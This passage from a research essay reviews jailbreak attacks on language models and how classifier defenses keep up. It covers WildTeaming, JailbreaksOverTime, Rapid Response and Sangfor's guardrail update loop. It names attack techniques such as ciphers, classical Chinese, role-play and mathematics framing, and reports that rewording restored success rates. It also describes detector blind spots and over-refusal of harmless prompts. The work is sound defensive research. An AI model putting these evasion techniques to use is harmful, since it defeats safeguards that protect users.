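Labeling errors make the groups look more alike. If only half of the conversations labeled as jailbreaks are jailbreaks, and the other half resemble normal conversations, a true delta of 0.40 would appear as 0.20. Jailbreaks mislabeled as normal would shrink the measured delta further, though they are probably a tiny share of the normal group.

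The measures also describe the text of an attack rather than the strategy behind it. A short, plain question that exploits a weakness in a model would count as simple, even if it took someone weeks to find. The study is evidence that real jailbreaks don't usually look complicated, but it is weaker evidence that they are easy to devise.

The study did not include synthetic attacks, but researchers could apply the same measures to those in WildJailbreak. The number of tactics gives no sign that these attacks are too elaborate, since they combine about 4.5 sampled tactics on average, while GPT-4 found an average of 6.26 in mined prompts. But GPT-4 also found nearly two tactics in plain requests, so its counts probably overstate how elaborate the mined prompts are.

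### Casual users and skilled attackers

How closely synthetic attacks resemble real ones also depends on which attackers a developer has in mind. Public logs mostly record casual users, who may try a prompt they found online and give up if it fails. A skilled attacker can study one system for weeks, test many variations and keep the successful ones private.

The mass-scale study found mostly negligible or small differences between specialized communities and general users, and larger differences between the two DEF CON events. This may not mean that experts write much like everyone else, because most of the conversations the researchers sampled from the specialized communities weren't jailbreak attempts. Many were general questions or tests of what the system could do.

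*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took most of its attacks from expert testers and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, rather than from academic papers.

How much each group matters depends on the damage it can do as well as on its size. If group *k* makes *nₖ* attempts, a share *sₖ* succeed, and each success does harm *hₖ*, the expected harm from all groups is

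*H* = Σ *nₖ* *sₖ* *hₖ*

where *k* runs over the groups. Suppose that casual users make 10,000 attempts, 5% succeed, and each success does 1 unit of harm, for a total of 500. If skilled attackers make only 10 attempts, but half succeed and each success does 1,000 units of harm, the total is 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a training set that matched the logs perfectly could still be a poor one. In this example, 99.9% of its attacks would come from the group that does less than a tenth of the harm.

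WildTeaming's even sampling of tactics and its wider range of requests both give rare attacks more weight than they have in the logs, which is an argument for using them. But sampling tactics evenly can't reproduce the skill of someone who watches a model's responses and changes approach, because WildTeaming writes each attack without seeing any response.

A developer could test separately for everyday misuse and for rarer, more serious harms. Testing a model on recent user prompts, in their natural proportions, would show how it handles everyday misuse and how often it refuses harmless requests. For the more serious harms, the developer would do better to pay skilled people to attack the model itself, over as many messages as they like.

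## Updating the tactic pool as attacks change

WildTeaming's tactics come from conversations held no later than May 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Users drop jailbreaks that stop working and copy the ones that still do, so a fixed pool resembles current attacks less over time. To keep up, a developer has to regularly identify new kinds of attack, confirm them with examples, generate harmful and harmless variants, retrain on them, and check for new over-refusal. Two studies from 2024 and 2025 tested parts of this process, and a security company has run most of it on live traffic since April 2026.

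### How jailbreaks age

Jailbreak prompts seem to stop working sooner than the tactics in them. *Do Anything Now* reports that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts tested had an attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. But rewording the most effective prompts raised their ASR from 47.7% to 51.7% when 1% of the words were changed, and to 85.7% when 10% were changed. The update apparently blocked specific wording more than the underlying tactics, which is another reason to collect tactics instead of whole prompts.

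The same study found 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreaks through this kind of rewording for over 100 days. The places where people share prompts also change. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks, but from September prompt-sharing websites supplied more than 75%. Anyone still monitoring only Reddit and Discord would have missed most of the new prompts.

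*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* reports that chatbot answers in WildChat, which covers one site, became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to model updates. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages hardly changed, so users didn't respond with more elaborate prompts. They may have switched to other tactics of similar complexity, which these measures wouldn't detect.

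### Testing detectors on later attacks

Most work on updating defenses concerns a separate classifier that screens prompts, because a developer can retrain a small classifier much more often than a large chat model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly such a classifier becomes outdated in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, trained a classifier on the first month, and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

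They then retrained the detector every week on all the data so far, using its own predictions as labels for the new prompts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a detector retrained with human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%.

The limit on false alarms matters because jailbreaks are rare. If 1,000 of a million prompts are jailbreaks, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces about 1,000 false alarms, roughly one for each jailbreak it catches. At 1%, it produces about 10,000.

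Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if it starts out accurate and attacks change slowly. When Piet and colleagues labeled only the first week of data by hand and retrained monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false alarm rate, almost the same as with no retraining. It also did badly against two automated methods missing from its training data, catching 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks that had drawn harmful answers.

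A second detector looks for unfamiliar attacks by checking what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. If a prompt draws a harmful answer, a language model separates the disguise from the request. The detector then puts ten other harmful requests into the same disguise and sends them to a small chat model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it labels the disguise a jailbreak. The detector caught 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks. On the main dataset it was less accurate than the retrained detector, so it is better suited to finding candidates for people to examine.

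The 2023 data probably make attacks look more stable than they were. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate which templates people would have tried each day, then added a different harmful request to each copy. Many of the later test prompts were therefore templates that the detector had already been trained on, with a new request. Piet and colleagues also left out multi-turn attacks and prompts written for a single request, including many long role-plays meant to produce explicit content.

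### Generating variants from a few examples

When an attack is new, a developer may have only a few examples of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could turn those few into enough training data. It used six attack strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation over several messages, and requests nested inside other tasks. For each strategy, Llama 3.1 70B received a successful example, summarized how it worked, and wrote versions for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 attempts in all.

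Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these variants. Fine-tuning the classifier that screens prompts, Llama Guard 2, worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the ASR by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as those using a different cipher. Filters that matched text patterns also did well on the original strategies, but their performance dropped more on the altered versions.

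When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier only on copies of the observed examples, the average ASR across both sets was 12%. With 1,000 variants per strategy, it was about 1.3%. Generating these variants is simpler than WildTeaming's task, because each variant keeps the strategy of one jailbreak and changes the request, while WildTeaming also changes the combination of tactics. The simpler task may be more urgent for a developer who has just seen a new attack.

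The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. Peng and colleagues report that refusals increased minimally with the fine-tuned classifier, but they measured this on WildChat prompts after filtering out inappropriate content. They had also trained the classifier on harmless WildChat prompts. Few of the test prompts would have resembled jailbreaks, and in WildTeaming's experiments over-refusal was worst on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

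Peng and colleagues also warn that responding quickly isn't enough when a single answer could cause serious harm, because the response begins only after an attack has worked. If attackers make *r* attempts an hour, a share *s* succeed, and the update takes *t* hours, the number of successes before the update is about

*r* × *s* × *t*

If attackers make 20 attempts an hour, half of them work, and an update takes 16 hours, 160 attacks succeed during the update, plus any that succeeded before someone noticed the problem. That might be tolerable for insults or spam, but not for help with a biological weapon.

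### An update loop in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop running at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that employs two of the researchers. Sangfor sells a guardrail, a small classifier that screens prompts and answers for its customers' chatbots. When the guardrail fails on a new jailbreak technique or on a kind of harm it was never trained to recognize, the loop updates it.

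People find the new techniques. Sangfor's defensive team collects them from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums, then writes a description of each with at least 30 examples. New kinds of harm usually come to light when a customer complains, but the system also searches for them. It converts each conversation *x* into a vector *φ*(*x*) and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

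*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′))]

The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data. About 1% of conversations would pass even if traffic still resembled the training data, so the system groups similar ones and sends a group for review only when it has at least 30 members. A person decides whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise. The minimum avoids wasted reviews, but a rare attack can go unnoticed.

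For a confirmed jailbreak technique, a language model turns the examples into a set of rewriting rules. One technique recasts requests in classical Chinese, and its four rules cover archaic language, figurative wording, literary framing and surface style. The system applies several rules in turn to a plain request *s* from a pool of more than 100,000:

*x* = (*oₖ* ∘ … ∘ *o*₁)(*s*)

Each *o* is a rule, and the rewritten request keeps the original's label. This is much like how WildTeaming combines tactics, except that all the rules come from one technique. Each update starts with about 4,000 synthetic examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new technique, 20% to 30% of the harmless examples are deliberately hard to tell from attacks. For a new kind of harm, all the harmless examples are, so the guardrail can't simply learn to block the topic.

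The final training data contain unequal numbers of harmless and harmful examples. The system runs the current guardrail eight times on each example and keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong at least once or is unsure about. It also adds a smaller number of easy examples, with a higher ratio for the class, harmless or harmful, that the guardrail handles better. The published totals imply that the role-play update used about 1,380 harmless examples and 855 harmful ones. It used more harmless examples because the old guardrail mostly failed by blocking harmless role-play. The gambling update used more harmful examples than harmless ones. Leaving out the easy examples lowered the guardrail's F1 by about nine points in both updates.

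Finally, the system retrains the guardrail from its base model on all the data kept so far. A new version goes into production if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its F1 on each earlier threat has dropped by no more than five points. A version that narrowly misses gets a round of reinforcement learning. If a version scores below 90% on the new threat, the system goes back to generating data. A person takes over after two failures.

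The table gives F1 for six of the updates, in the order Sangfor made them.

| New threat | First version | Just before its update | Just after | Final version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
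| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Requests written as mathematics | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Later updates reduced earlier gains only slightly. F1 on six general safety tests also stayed about the same or improved between the first and final versions, falling by at most 0.2 points.

On role-play prompts, the update mostly reduced over-blocking, an improvement that counting only missed attacks would not show. The first version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 430 of the 643 harmless ones (66.9%). The updated version caught 97.7% and flagged 11 of the harmless ones.

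Sangfor's rule for releasing a version doesn't directly limit false alarms. On the role-play test, a guardrail that caught every harmful prompt but also flagged 132 harmless ones would still have an F1 of 95%, despite blocking a fifth of the harmless prompts. A separate limit on false alarms, like the one Piet and colleagues used, would prevent this.

Most of these test prompts come from Sangfor's own traffic, so the researchers also recreated three published attacks that use the same disguises but that the system had not trained on. The final F1 scores on these were between 92.4% and 97.1%. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, so precision is automatically 100% and F1 is higher than the share of attacks caught. The F1 scores imply that this share rose substantially, from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, 70% to 94% for role-play and 56% to 86% for mathematics.

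An update took 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, and about two of those hours required people. Staff took 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that had little training data and that the models generating the examples handled poorly. The system also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it would miss attacks spread over several messages.

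The comparison with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) supports having people confirm new threats. AdaptiveGuard updates itself when prompts look different from its training data. In Ming and colleagues' tests, it never reacted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because both looked like ordinary text. It reacted to the three jailbreak techniques, but its final scores were lower than those of Sangfor's system.

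The operator also decides what counts as harm. Sangfor's categories follow local content rules and include denying fundamental state institutions, so the same loop could extend political censorship as efficiently as protection against fraud.

### Whether new jailbreaks reuse old tactics

A tactic pool would stay useful for longer if most new jailbreaks combined old tactics. A developer could then prepare for many future attacks by combining the pool's tactics in new ways, and would only occasionally need to mine new logs.

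Some evidence suggests that jailbreak tactics change slowly. Piet and colleagues trained their detector only once, and nine months later it still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, although repeated templates account for part of that result. Ming and colleagues call role-play one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, but Sangfor's list of new threats includes it because the guardrail still handled it badly. A company's list of new threats can therefore overstate how much attackers have invented.

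The requests written as mathematics are harder to explain this way. The first five updates, two of which dealt with other jailbreak techniques, raised the guardrail's F1 on these requests only from 58.0% to 68.7%. The sixth, built for this technique, raised it to 97.0%. However, the earlier updates covered few techniques, and nobody tested whether a guardrail trained on combinations from a broad pool such as WildTeaming's would have done better.

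The failed update also shows that a tactic in the pool is useful only if the attacker model can apply it. Using rare languages was not a new tactic, as Piet and colleagues list it among the early hand-written ways to jailbreak a model. The update failed because Sangfor's models couldn't write good examples in the language concerned.

Whether a jailbreak uses a new tactic also depends on how broadly one defines a tactic. Writing a prompt in Classical Chinese counts as new if the pool lists particular styles of writing, but not if it has an entry for unusual text forms. With broad enough definitions, every jailbreak reuses old tactics, but this doesn't show whether an old pool would protect a model.

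A fair test would fix the definitions first. Researchers could then extract tactics from jailbreaks written after a cutoff date and count how many match the old pool. They would also need to compare two samples from the same period, since LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat shared only a minority of their clusters despite overlapping in time. If 80% of tactic mentions matched between two samples from 2023, and 75% matched between a 2023 sample and a 2026 sample, only five of the 25 points of mismatch would be due to age.

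One new tactic could account for most of the successful attacks, so counting tactics isn't enough. The researchers should also train one model on combinations from the old pool and another on the same number of attacks from an updated pool, then test both on later jailbreaks. The claim would be doubtful if the old-pool model failed much more often, especially if the jailbreaks stopped working without the new tactics. If the two models did about equally well, updating the pool would be less urgent.

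### Access to current attacks

Outside researchers would struggle to run these tests because they can't see current traffic. Piet and colleagues write that testing on model providers' own traffic would be most accurate but that privacy restrictions rule it out, so they simulated users' choices from votes on a website.

Public sources also disappear or lack dates. The website that Piet and colleagues used is no longer maintained, and ShareGPT has closed. Of the six collections in the mass-scale study, only WildChat had enough dated conversations to follow changes over many months. Some Discord servers where people trade jailbreaks require an invitation, so outsiders may see a prompt only after it has spread.

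Privacy is a good reason not to publish raw logs. People put names, health problems and work documents into prompts, and removing a username doesn't remove those details. Asking for consent makes publication more defensible but discourages the users whose attacks matter most. Operators also have reason to withhold attacks that still work, since publishing them would help others use them.

Researchers without logs can generate attacks instead. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guardrail that keeps training on attacks from an attacker model that also evolves. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks can't measure how well it handles the attacks users are trying now.

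Operators could share more without publishing conversations. Sangfor has released its test sets, which include about 9,500 harmful and harmless cases for the six threats, most of them from production traffic. An operator could also publish each new tactic's name, definition and monthly counts after fixing the weakness. A definition reveals much less about a user than a prompt does, and it is what a method like WildTeaming needs to compose new attacks.

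Outsiders would still have to trust the operator's choice of what to release. To check it, they could send the operator a detector to run on recent traffic and get back only the error rates. An independent auditor with access to a sample of the traffic could confirm that the operator had not left out the most embarrassing failures.
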